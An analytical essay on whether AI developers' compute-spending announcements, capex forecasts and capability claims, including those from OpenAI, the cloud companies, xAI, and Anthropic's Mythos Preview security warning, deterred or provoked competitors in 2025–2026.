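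By November 2025 Altman was speaking of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The following February, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. Many people took this as a cut of more than half, but the two figures cover different periods. Spreading each of OpenAI's figures evenly over its period gives a better comparison:

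| When the figure appeared or circulated | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | 8 years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | 2026–2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026, in a private presentation | $856 billion | 2026–2030 | $171 billion |
| September 2026 | $750 billion | to 2030 | $150 billion |

On this basis the February revision was a cut of about 31%. The cut may have been even smaller, because OpenAI presumably planned to spend more later in the eight-year period. The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation that the Financial Times obtained. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that it covers infrastructure as well as compute, so part of the rise may come from counting more kinds of spending. 金融界's *OpenAI上调2030年算力支出预测至7500亿美元 仍称算力不足* (2026) gives the $750 billion figure and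 reports that OpenAI still considered itself very short of compute.

These revisions are some evidence about OpenAI's intent. A company that wanted to frighten competitors would give the public a larger figure than it gave its partners, but in 2026 OpenAI's public figure was smaller than its private one. The public figure had circulated five months earlier, and the plan may have changed in between. Still, OpenAI seems to have been more worried that year about looking reckless to investors than weak to rivals.

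The revisions also provide a rough test of whether the large figures were deterring competitors. If they were, the apparent cut in February should have encouraged those competitors. Anthropic did buy far more compute after February than before, but its revenue was also growing extraordinarily fast, which is enough to explain the increase.

### Letters of intent, options and contracts

OpenAI's $1.4 trillion total combined agreements that bound it to very different degrees. A letter of intent records what two companies hope to agree on, and either can usually withdraw. An option gives its holder the right to buy but doesn't oblige it to do so. A binding contract requires the buyer to pay, or at least to pay a penalty if it cancels.

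How firmly a developer has committed to building a data centre matters to its competitors. Suppose the data centre will cost $10 billion, and nobody yet knows what the capacity will be worth when it opens. With only a letter of intent, the developer goes ahead if the capacity turns out to be worth more than $10 billion. With a contract that charges $4 billion for cancelling, it goes ahead if the capacity is worth more than $6 billion, because it then loses less by finishing than by paying the penalty. The contract therefore adds capacity when the market is weak, which is when extra capacity hurts competitors most, whereas a letter of intent or an option adds capacity only when the market is strong enough to have room for others. However, the holder of an option may keep a scarce site from everyone else while it decides.

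OpenAI's most famous letter of intent was replaced by a smaller deal. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's chips. By early 2026 this had become a $30 billion share purchase, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). A competitor that had cut its plans because of the letter would have been reacting to a sum more than three times the size of the later deal.

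In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of chips from the chipmaker AMD over several years. AMD granted OpenAI warrants, which let it buy AMD shares for almost nothing. OpenAI receives the warrants in stages as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price rises. The warrants make OpenAI more likely to complete the purchase, because each delivery is worth more to it than the computing alone.

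Oracle's agreements are relatively binding. 金融界 puts them at 6 gigawatts in total, mostly still in development, and reports that OpenAI extended its contract with Amazon's cloud business to eight years and $138 billion. In November 2026, OpenAI signed another contract, for 457 megawatts over six years from a smaller supplier (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Even a firmly worded contract of this kind depends on the buyer's ability to pay. Stan puts OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue at roughly $36 billion and notes that its partners are financing much of the construction. In October, OpenAI lowered the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to about $20 billion because investors were growing more cautious (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

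A richer company can make a commitment more credible by guaranteeing the payments. Nvidia offered to do this for a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI is leasing from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) gives the campus's eventual size as 8 gigawatts, while *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives 10. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that Nvidia had cut its initial guarantee from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion. The smaller guarantee covers only a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts, so it comes to about $28 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $31 billion for the original offer spread over 8 gigawatts. Nvidia was still willing to back each gigawatt almost as heavily,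 but no longer willing to back the second half of the campus in advance, and a competitor should probably not have counted on that half either.

### What was running by late 2026

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found work under way at all seven American sites in April 2026, with more than 9 gigawatts planned by 2029. Only 0.3 gigawatts was running, all of it at Abilene. Epoch AI had halved its earlier estimate of 0.6 gigawatts after Oracle published a figure that implied less. Satellite images can show that a building is finished but not whether the chips inside are switched on, so even competitors who watch closely can overestimate how much computing power OpenAI has running.

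Abilene caught up during the year, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now lists it as operational, with 824 megawatts for computing equipment and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Including cooling and other needs, its total power is about the 1.2 gigawatts originally planned for the site. That is roughly an eighth of the 10 gigawatts Stargate was meant to reach in four years, nearly half of which have passed. Because construction takes time, the project could still catch up, and in April Epoch AI judged that it had enough time to finish by 2029. But Abilene is OpenAI's only large site in operation, and Oracle began it before the Stargate announcement.

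Two competitors had larger sites by then. Epoch AI ranks Musk's Colossus 2 first at 1,246 megawatts and an Amazon campus that serves Anthropic second at 1,037, with Abilene third. Musk had said that Stargate lacked the money, so he had little reason to be deterred. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that Stargate's sites were taking longer to build and costing more than competitors' sites. The Stargate sites' developers had decided to build power plants on site to avoid the long wait for a grid connection.

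OpenAI also gave up a planned expansion of Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and moved that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft, which had declined to build OpenAI's giant data centre in 2024, then took over the adjacent 900 megawatts. An announcement can pre-empt rivals only if the developer keeps the sites it has claimed, which OpenAI did not do here.

The other sites depend increasingly on politics. In November 2026 Texas permitted a gas plant of nearly 2.6 gigawatts for the Stargate campus in Shackelford County. But Thomas (2026) notes in Cleanview's newsletter that the state's governor-elect had campaigned on pausing such permits. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed revising its expectations for 2027 after that month's elections. Some of OpenAI's plans are too far off to affect a competitor's plans for its next model. For example,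 a 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia will first receive power in 2028 and won't be finished until 2032, according to now 財經's *AI丨OpenAI算力開支目標飆升至7500億美元* (2026).

### The memory-chip agreements

On 1 October 2025 Altman was in Seoul, where Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply Stargate with memory. The two companies make most of the world's DRAM, the fast memory that every AI chip needs. They and OpenAI gave a figure of up to 900,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips). Analysts put world production at a little over 2.2 million a month, so the maximum would be about 40% of it.

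A purchase on this scale could hurt competitors whether or not they believed anything OpenAI said. If production stayed at 2.25 million wafers and OpenAI took 900,000, everyone else would have to share 1.35 million, and prices would rise until some buyers dropped out. Manufacturers could preserve everyone else's supply by expanding production by 900,000 wafers, but new memory factories take years to build, so in the short run the outcome would be closer to the shortage.

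Memory prices had begun to climb before October, because manufacturers had invested little after a slump in 2023 and every AI developer now wanted memory at once. Prices then rose steeply over the following months, and some hardware commentators accused OpenAI of cornering the market, but the rise is poor evidence for this because it started before the letters. The letters may have made things worse by alarming other buyers into ordering early, which would mean those buyers were matching OpenAI rather than being deterred.

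The size of the figure is more suspicious. Epoch AI reports 50,000 AI chips in each of Abilene's eight buildings, or 400,000 in all. Suppose that each chip, with its share of the server around it, needs a whole wafer of memory, which is probably generous for the chips of 2025. Then 900,000 wafers a month would equip more than two Abilenes every month, or

12 × (900,000 ÷ 400,000) × 1.2 GW ≈ 32 GW a year.

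That is more than the roughly 30 gigawatts that OpenAI was supposed to buy with $1.4 trillion over eight years. Later chips need more memory, but even if they needed twice as much, OpenAI could not have built data centres fast enough to use all the memory.

OpenAI had signed letters of intent for the memory wafers but had not ordered them. It did not have to buy them, and the manufacturers remained free to sell them to Google if Google paid more. A company that orders far more of a scarce input than it can use may well be trying to keep it from others, but to do that OpenAI would have had to turn the letters into contracts and pay for memory that it then left unused or resold.

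An innocent explanation fits at least as well. OpenAI expected a shortage and wanted its suppliers to expand. Memory makers had lost a lot of money in earlier downturns after building too much, so Samsung and SK Hynix would expand only if they believed that the demand was coming. Announcing a very large figure beside the Korean president helped to persuade them, and it also benefited the manufacturers, whose share prices rose. In that case, the letters would eventually have helped OpenAI's competitors, who would also buy from the enlarged factories. OpenAI's 2022 messages about making life harder for Stability AI show that its leaders were capable of wanting to hinder competitors, but no public evidence connects that motive to its plans for buying memory. The number of wafers that OpenAI paid for but did not use would be the best evidence either way.

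### Amodei warns against buying too much

Dario Amodei was the most prominent critic of this kind of spending among OpenAI's direct competitors. At a New York Times conference in December 2025, he said that some companies, which he did not name, were "YOLOing", or taking reckless risks. In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic did not buy much more compute, given how soon he expected extremely powerful AI. Amodei answered that a developer has to order its compute a year or two ahead, and that if it ordered enough for revenue of $1 trillion but earned only $800 billion, it could not avoid bankruptcy.

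A small misjudgment of growth can cause an error of that size. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at around $10 billion a year at the end of 2025. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to 10 × 10 × 10 = $1,000 billion, while ninefold growth would bring it to 10 × 9 × 9 = $810 billion. A developer that had committed the whole trillion to compute would be $190 billion short in a single year because its revenue grew ninefold a year instead of tenfold.

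The argument is sound, but it also served Anthropic's interests. Anthropic had announced less capacity than OpenAI and had to explain why to its investors and customers. It would also have gained if OpenAI's lenders had become nervous, whether or not the danger was real, so the warning was not self-signalling. OpenAI told investors about its lower target a week after the podcast appeared. Amodei's remark cannot have caused the change, because a company does not redo a five-year spending plan in a week, but the timing could easily be mistaken for evidence of deterrence.

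Anthropic was already buying on a large scale when Amodei spoke. In October 2025 it had agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, and in November it announced $50 billion of its own data centres and a $30 billion contract with Microsoft's cloud. By October 2026 it had contracted for 15 gigawatts, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), an analysis of the company's energy use. Abilene cost $31.2 billion, which is $26 billion per gigawatt of the whole site's power, or $38 billion per gigawatt of the computing equipment's power. At those prices, 15 gigawatts would cost $390–570 billion to build, nearly as much as the target OpenAI had given its investors in February.

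This only partly reversed Amodei's position. He had warned against ordering ahead of revenue, and Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $30 billion by April 2026. Other companies are also building most of the capacity and carry part of the risk. Better Data Center Project could tie only 5.9–9.6 of the 15 gigawatts to particular sites, so Anthropic may still be able to change or delay some of the rest. But it has already paid $3.4 billion to secure 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators. A competitor that concluded from the February warning that Anthropic would stay small would have been badly wrong by the autumn.

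Anthropic got some of its capacity from a rival. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic among the users of Musk's largest data centre, which Musk's company also uses to develop its own models. Musk rented part of the data centre to a competitor, an option missing from Dixit's model, where the owner of a finished plant can use it only to compete.

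## Cluster sizes and spending forecasts at Meta, xAI and the cloud companies

Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company Alphabet own much of the computing capacity that AI developers rent, and Meta builds on a similar scale for itself. All four tell investors each quarter what they expect to spend. Rivals can compare each forecast with the previous one and with actual spending, so they have had many chances to respond and to learn whose figures to trust. Elon Musk's xAI has made claims about its chips and upcoming models much less regularly, and rivals have had more trouble checking them.

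### Two years of forecasts

The table gives the four companies' capex forecasts in billions of dollars. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the 2026 forecasts, and the earlier ones come from the companies' results calls. Microsoft is hard to compare with the others because its financial year ends in June and for a long time it gave no calendar-year figure.

| When the companies reported | Year forecast | Microsoft | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta |
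|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2024 | 2024 | above 56 (year to June 2025) | about 12 or more a quarter | above 30 in the second half | 37–40 |
| January–February 2025 | 2025 | 80 (year to June 2025) | about 75 | about 100 | 60–65 |
| April–May 2025 | 2025 | slower growth from July | about 75 | about 100 | 64–72 |
| July 2025 | 2025 | above 30 in the next quarter | about 85 | about 118 | 66–72 |
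| October 2025 | 2025 | faster growth than the year before | 91–93 | about 125 | 70–72 |
| January–February 2026 | 2026 | above 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175–185 | about 200 | 115–135 |
| July 2026 | 2026 | 175, down from 190 in April | 195–205 | about 220 | 130–145 |
| October 2026 | 2026 | 170 | 195–205 | about 220 | 135–145 |

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta never lowered a forecast, and in 2025 all three spent more than they had first announced. Alphabet initially forecast about $75 billion for that year and spent around $90 billion. A company bluffing to scare rivals would instead name a large figure early and then spend less. These forecasts are also meant for shareholders, who often dislike increases. Meta's shares fell in October 2025 when it raised the bottom of its forecast range to $70 billion, as Newsday reported, and said spending would grow faster in 2026.

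Only Microsoft's forecast fell, mainly because of an accounting change. In April 2026 Microsoft expected to spend about $190 billion in the calendar year. In July it lowered this to $175 billion but left its planned investment unchanged. It had decided that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease on a building that lasts 15 years is much like a purchase, so it counts as capital spending. If the building lasts 25 years, the same lease covers only 60% of its life and counts as rent.

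Microsoft cut its spending forecast by another $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in providing capacity it had planned to lease. According to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), the delayed contracts have slipped into the first half of 2027. A competitor that followed only the headline figures would have thought Microsoft had scaled back its plans by $20 billion in six months, but the reduction came from an accounting change and late deliveries.

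### The argument that each increase provokes the next

In an essay for Sequoia Capital on the game theory of capex, David Cahn argues that the cloud companies are caught in a cycle of spending increases. They have a business worth $250 billion a year to defend, so they cannot wait to see how AI turns out. Each can afford to respond to the others' latest increase, and each becomes more confident as it commits more. Cahn also suggests that building too much may be a rational defense if only companies that can survive large write-offs are able to compete. The same spending could therefore lead large rivals to spend more while deterring small ones.

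Supporters of this argument often quote Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst asked whether the industry might have built too much by the following year. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that Alphabet could find other uses for any infrastructure it did not need.

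A little arithmetic shows how this reasoning could feed an arms race. Suppose a company loses *U* if it builds too little and demand turns out to be high, and loses *O* if it builds too much and demand turns out to be low. If the probability of high demand is *p*, it should build when *pU* > (1 − *p*)*O*, which means when

*p* > *O* / (*U* + *O*).

If *U* is twice *O*, the company should build only if *p* is above one third. If *U* is five times *O*, a probability above one sixth is enough. A competitor's expansion can raise *U*, because customers Google turns away can go to the competitor, so Google should build on weaker evidence of demand. But the competitor's extra capacity also makes it less likely that Google's will be needed, which lowers *p*. Unless the effect on *U* outweighs the effect on *p*, Pichai's remark doesn't imply that Google should match the expansion.

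When an analyst questioned Alphabet's budget, Pichai defended it by saying that the company had to be "at the front", but he named no competitor. On the same call, Alphabet repeated its existing forecast of roughly $12 billion or more a quarter, so his most quoted remark about the race came with no new spending.

### The common-cause explanation

The companies say they are building because they cannot meet demand. In April 2026 Microsoft expected to remain short of capacity at least until the end of the year. In October, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) quoted Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeded supply. Revenue growth is stronger evidence of demand, because a company asking shareholders to accept higher spending would say this anyway. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports that its Azure cloud business grew by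 48% in a year. Google's cloud revenue grew by 82%, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026).

This demand partly depends on the race, however. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had $678 billion in signed contracts that it had yet to fulfil, 84% more than a year earlier. Excluding OpenAI, the total grew by only 25%. The total a year earlier must have been about $368 billion, so customers other than OpenAI added at most a quarter of that, or $92 billion. OpenAI therefore accounted for at least $218 billion of the $310 billion increase, or 70%. Anthropic has also committed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity.

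If OpenAI orders more capacity because it fears Anthropic, the cloud companies will all see demand rise at once. Rivalry between developers would then be behind the spending, even if no cloud company were reacting to another's forecast. This explanation has limits, since nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than frontier developers. Developers matter much more for the capacity Microsoft has promised than for what it sells now.

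Higher prices are another, simpler common cause. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its April forecast to more expensive components, which would add 15% to a budget of $165 billion. Between January and October 2026, forecasts rose by 10% at Amazon, 11% at Alphabet and 12% at Meta, using the midpoints of Alphabet's and Meta's ranges. If these three companies faced similar price increases and had not allowed for them in January, prices could explain all of the revisions, without any of the three planning to install more chips than before.

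### What the timing shows

Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta all announced higher spending in results calls on the afternoon of 29 October 2025, so none could have been responding to what the others said that day. The companies would raise their forecasts together if demand or prices drove them all, whereas if each increase provoked the next, the increases would come in turn, with enough time in between to order chips.

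Alphabet's spending increase in early 2026 also came too soon after Meta's to be a response to it. Meta announced in late January that it would spend up to $135 billion, nearly twice its 2025 total. A week later, Alphabet said it would roughly double its own budget. No company plans $90 billion of extra spending in a week, and Alphabet had already told investors in October to expect a significant increase.

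Neither case rules out a slower response. The companies report every quarter and nearly always raise their figures, so almost any increase follows a rival's increase three months earlier and can look like a response to it. Chips and data centres also take so long to obtain that a real response to a forecast would often appear only in the following year's budget, after prices, demand and chip designs had also changed.

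Microsoft's April forecast offers a slightly better test because it surprised analysts, who had expected about $155 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By July the other three had all raised their January forecasts. This fits the escalation argument, but component prices might explain increases of about that size. SiliconANGLE noted that Microsoft held its plan steady in July while some of its cloud rivals raised theirs, and that investors were probably relieved.

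The late deliveries at Microsoft in October 2026 resemble the car makers' strikes in Doyle and Snyder's study because they reduce one company's capacity without changing demand. If rivals respond to each other's capacity, they should now be trying to win the customers Microsoft cannot serve, but the delay should make little difference if they respond only to demand. Alphabet reported on the same day as Microsoft, and Amazon reported a day later, too soon for either to react, so the forecasts of early 2027 will be the first that could reflect a response.

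On this evidence, the common causes explain the 2026 revisions better than escalation does. Competition probably had more influence on the initial size of the budgets, since a company with no rivals could have waited for better chips and would hardly have doubled its spending in a year. But the presence of rivals can have that effect even if companies pay little attention to each other's forecasts.

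### Colossus and OpenAI's search for compute

In July 2024, Musk announced that xAI had begun training on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, and called the cluster the most powerful in the world. The local utility was then able to supply about 8 megawatts. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so that was enough for some 6,000 chips. xAI brought in gas turbines to run more of them. Later claims also tended to come before the hardware was fully working:

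| Date | What Musk said | What others found |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Training has begun on 100,000 chips | Grid power for about 6,000, plus gas turbines |
| September 2024 | All 100,000 are online, and the number will double within months | Too little power to run them all at once, according to The Information |
| July 2025 | 230,000 chips are running, and the first of 550,000 more will start within weeks at Colossus 2 | xAI had roughly doubled the first site by early 2025 |
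| January 2026 | Colossus 2 is running at one gigawatt | Cooling for about 350 megawatts, by Epoch AI's estimate |

Even if the true figure was twice Epoch AI's estimate, it was well below Musk's claim. But Colossus 2 had passed one gigawatt by late 2026. Musk's claims were premature, and a competitor that dismissed them as false would have made a worse mistake than one that assumed the capacity would arrive half a year later than he said.

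Some competitors took Colossus seriously. The Information reported in the autumn of 2024 that Altman had told Microsoft executives he was worried that xAI would soon have more computing power than OpenAI. It also reported that OpenAI thought Microsoft was supplying chips too slowly and that OpenAI was looking elsewhere for data centres. Because Altman reportedly raised his concern in private, this is some of the most direct evidence that one developer's expansion made another want to expand faster.

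Altman had an interest in saying it, though, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for its chips, and telling a supplier that a competitor is getting ahead is a good way to hurry it. OpenAI's search also started earlier. It was already discussing its giant data centre with Microsoft in spring 2024, and it agreed to use Oracle's data centres that June, a month before Musk said that training had begun in Memphis. Colossus may have made OpenAI more impatient and contributed to Stargate, but it did not give OpenAI the idea. Altman was worried about how fast xAI had built a real cluster, which Musk's posts publicised and exaggerated.

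xAI had been renting chips from Oracle and had discussed a much larger deal. In July 2024 Musk said the company would build its new cluster, Colossus, itself because its competitiveness depended on being faster than everybody else. xAI was a year old and well behind, so Musk may have been trying to match the leaders. He may equally have wanted to impress investors, who put another $6 billion into the company that December.

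In October 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 H100s, a cluster "bigger than anything that I've seen reported". He evidently followed what competitors said about their clusters and wanted to be seen to have a bigger one. In July 2025 he announced a one-gigawatt cluster for 2026 and another that could grow to five gigawatts, and promised his researchers more compute per person than any other laboratory offered. He was hiring rivals' staff at the time, so he probably meant that promise more for recruits than for Musk or Altman.

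The size of Meta's clusters was a poor predictor of the quality of its models. Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out in April 2025, and Meta never released the largest version. In Meta (2026), the company's third-quarter results, Zuckerberg described Muse Wonder as Meta's first frontier model, two years after he had claimed that Meta had the largest known cluster.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, running for 100 days at 40% of its maximum speed, would complete

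100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is more than three times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, according to what its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said on 4 December 2026. A rival that had planned its training runs to keep up with the announced clusters would have overestimated the compute it needed to compete with Anthropic.

### Musk's forecasts for Grok

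Musk has also forecast when xAI's Grok models would appear and how good they would be.

| Model | When Musk said it would come | When it came |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2024 |
| Grok 3 | End of 2024 | February 2025 |
| Grok 3.5 | Early May 2025 | Never released under that name |
| Grok 4 | Just after 4 July 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
| Grok 5 | End of 2025, then early 2026 | Not out by 10 November 2026 |

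Elon Musk was right about the release dates of Grok 2 and Grok 4 when he gave them a few weeks ahead, but wrong about Grok 3.5, which he promised within a week. His longer forecasts were much less accurate. In July 2024 he said that Grok 3 would be the most powerful AI by every measure by December. It came out about seven weeks late and was competitive with the best models on several tests, but not on every measure. In the autumn of 2025 he thought Grok 5 had a chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly anything a person can. A year later, xAI had not released it.

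On 10 November 2026, Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). He also predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, by January or February 2027. The admission is believable because Musk gained nothing obvious from it. The prediction deserves much less trust, because he would want customers and investors to believe it even if it were false, and his earlier dates for the same model were wrong by about a year.

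The prediction would also be a weak deterrent even if Anthropic believed it. Anthropic will presumably have released something better than Opus 5.5 by February, and a lab that hears a rival is three months behind has more reason to hurry than to give up. There is no sign that Anthropic or anyone else changed a training run because of what Musk said about Grok. Customers are the more likely audience, since some might put off signing with Anthropic if they expect a better Grok soon. Control Data complained that its customers had delayed in the same way while waiting for IBM.

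### Microsoft cancels leases in early 2025

Microsoft's retreat, the clearest by any of these companies, began before Stargate. In February 2025, analysts at TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two data-centre landlords. A month later, they reported that it had abandoned about 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. Some investors took this to mean that the industry had built too much. In April, Microsoft also paused a $1 billion project in Ohio.

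The six months of cancellations began in the autumn of 2024, so the January announcement of Stargate cannot have caused the earlier ones. Microsoft's reluctance to build for OpenAI, which TD Cowen gave as the main reason, could have caused them. Lack of money was not the problem, because Microsoft did not cut its $80 billion budget and spent about $88 billion on capex, including leases, in the year to June 2025.

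Competitors reacted much as GM did to strikes at Ford. TD Cowen reported that Google took over some of the capacity Microsoft had abandoned outside the United States, and Meta took over some inside it. Google and Meta apparently treated the cancellations as news about Microsoft alone. If they had read them as bad news about demand, they would have cut back too.

By October 2025 Microsoft was telling investors that it was short of capacity, and it signed large contracts with specialist suppliers such as Nebius and IREN, which rent out data centres full of Nvidia chips. A year later, late deliveries from suppliers held back its spending. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that IREN moved a target of more than $4 billion in annual revenue into 2027 and that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with such suppliers.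 Microsoft may well have been better off keeping some of the leases it gave up.

### After the share falls of autumn 2026

Technology shares were already falling before three of the four companies reported in October. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq had its worst day since June on 22 October. Meta had raised the bottom of its spending forecast range the day before. Alphabet and Amazon reported the following week, and both still kept their forecasts and said they would spend considerably more in 2027. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion together that year.

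The four companies have more financial reason to stop than they did when Cahn wrote that they could easily afford each escalation. In the year to September 2026, their combined free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capex, fell 70% from a year before to $62 billion. In the last quarter of that period, it was negative at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Meta plans to move money from its virtual-reality business to AI and create a new class of shares, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

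Microsoft was the only company to lower its forecast, and its free cash flow was still positive. A shortage of cash does not explain the cut, because the three companies that were shorter of cash would have cut first. A rival's announcement does not explain it either, because Microsoft had customers waiting for capacity that its suppliers were late in delivering.

The largest falls in share prices came after the forecasts. The Nasdaq lost 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). None of the four companies has published a new annual forecast since, and the next are due in late January and early February 2027, so the lack of cuts is weak evidence of how much the falls will matter. Even a worried company could not cut spending quickly, because it has existing commitments. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in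 future purchase commitments, some of them for energy and for chips it will sell to others, and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet begun.

The change in mood affected companies that depend on outside money sooner. OpenAI lowered its funding target in October and reconsidered its plans for 2027 in November, and both decisions fit a shortage of finance and political trouble much better than fear of a competitor. If Alphabet or Meta lowers its spending forecast in early 2027, falling share prices and negative cash flow will be the obvious explanation. Showing that an announcement deterred it will take more specific evidence, such as a cancelled site that a rival's new campus had made unprofitable.

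## Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic was warning competitors about a model it had already built, whereas a spending forecast shows them what a company hopes to build. Competitors could respond to the warning by taking more care or by hurrying to catch up.

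### What Anthropic announced

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

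Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic said such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, so defenders had to act before attackers had comparable tools. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

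Outsiders could check part of this. The owners of the three programs above had already fixed the flaws, so Anthropic could publish the details. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can check that it produces the same code. A match would show that Anthropic knew of the flaw in April. Outsiders have no comparable way to check claims about future models and clusters.

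There is little sign that Anthropic meant to deter competitors. It gave the model to Google, a direct competitor, and invited other AI developers to help set security standards. But it also wrote that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model yet developed on a variety of coding tasks. Defenders didn't need to know this to repair their software, and the claim was more likely meant for customers and investors than for competitors.

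### The charge of fear-based marketing

Two weeks later, Sam Altman discussed Mythos in a podcast interview, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). Ding reports that Altman called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing". Altman was talking about a competitor's product, and he had issued a milder warning himself in February. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the company's risk scale. OpenAI released that model with extra safeguards.

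Altman's suspicion is common. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that warnings of human extinction can also advertise the power of the technology. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Both are writing about AI in general, whereas the Mythos warning was much narrower and easier to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, published the day the warning appeared, the independent programmer Willison (2026) accepted the case for restricting the model.

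Anthropic's warning could be both true and good marketing. Anthropic gave up the money it could have earned from a general release, which makes the restriction a costly signal that it took the danger seriously. The cost was limited, though, because Anthropic planned to charge participants once their credits ran out, and because restricting access to a model attracts a lot of attention. Since the published flaws were real, Altman's charge is best read as a complaint about what Anthropic emphasized.

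### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI had started its own programme for defenders two months before Anthropic's warning. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, described a pilot that checked users' identities and let them do security work with fewer restrictions. Security teams could also apply to an invitation-only tier for more capable models, and OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits.

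On 9 April, two days after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small group of partners. The story first said that OpenAI would restrict its next model, which would have looked like an imitation of Anthropic, but Axios then corrected it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is building a cybersecurity product for a select group of companies*, the limits applied only to the separate product, which OpenAI would distribute through the February pilot.

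OpenAI expanded the pilot on 14 April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a program without its source code. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) presented this as a continuation of work begun in 2023 and as preparation for OpenAI's own more capable models, and did not mention Mythos. Willison (2026) nevertheless described GPT-5.4-Cyber as OpenAI's answer to Mythos.

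The dates do not justify confidence in that reading. The February pilot cannot have been a response to an April warning, and a product that OpenAI was finalising within two days of the warning must already have been well under way. OpenAI may have brought the launch forward a little or let in more people than it had planned, but no public document shows either. Some of Anthropic's partners had also been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and if OpenAI hurried because it heard about the model from one of them, it was responding to a leak rather than to the announcement.

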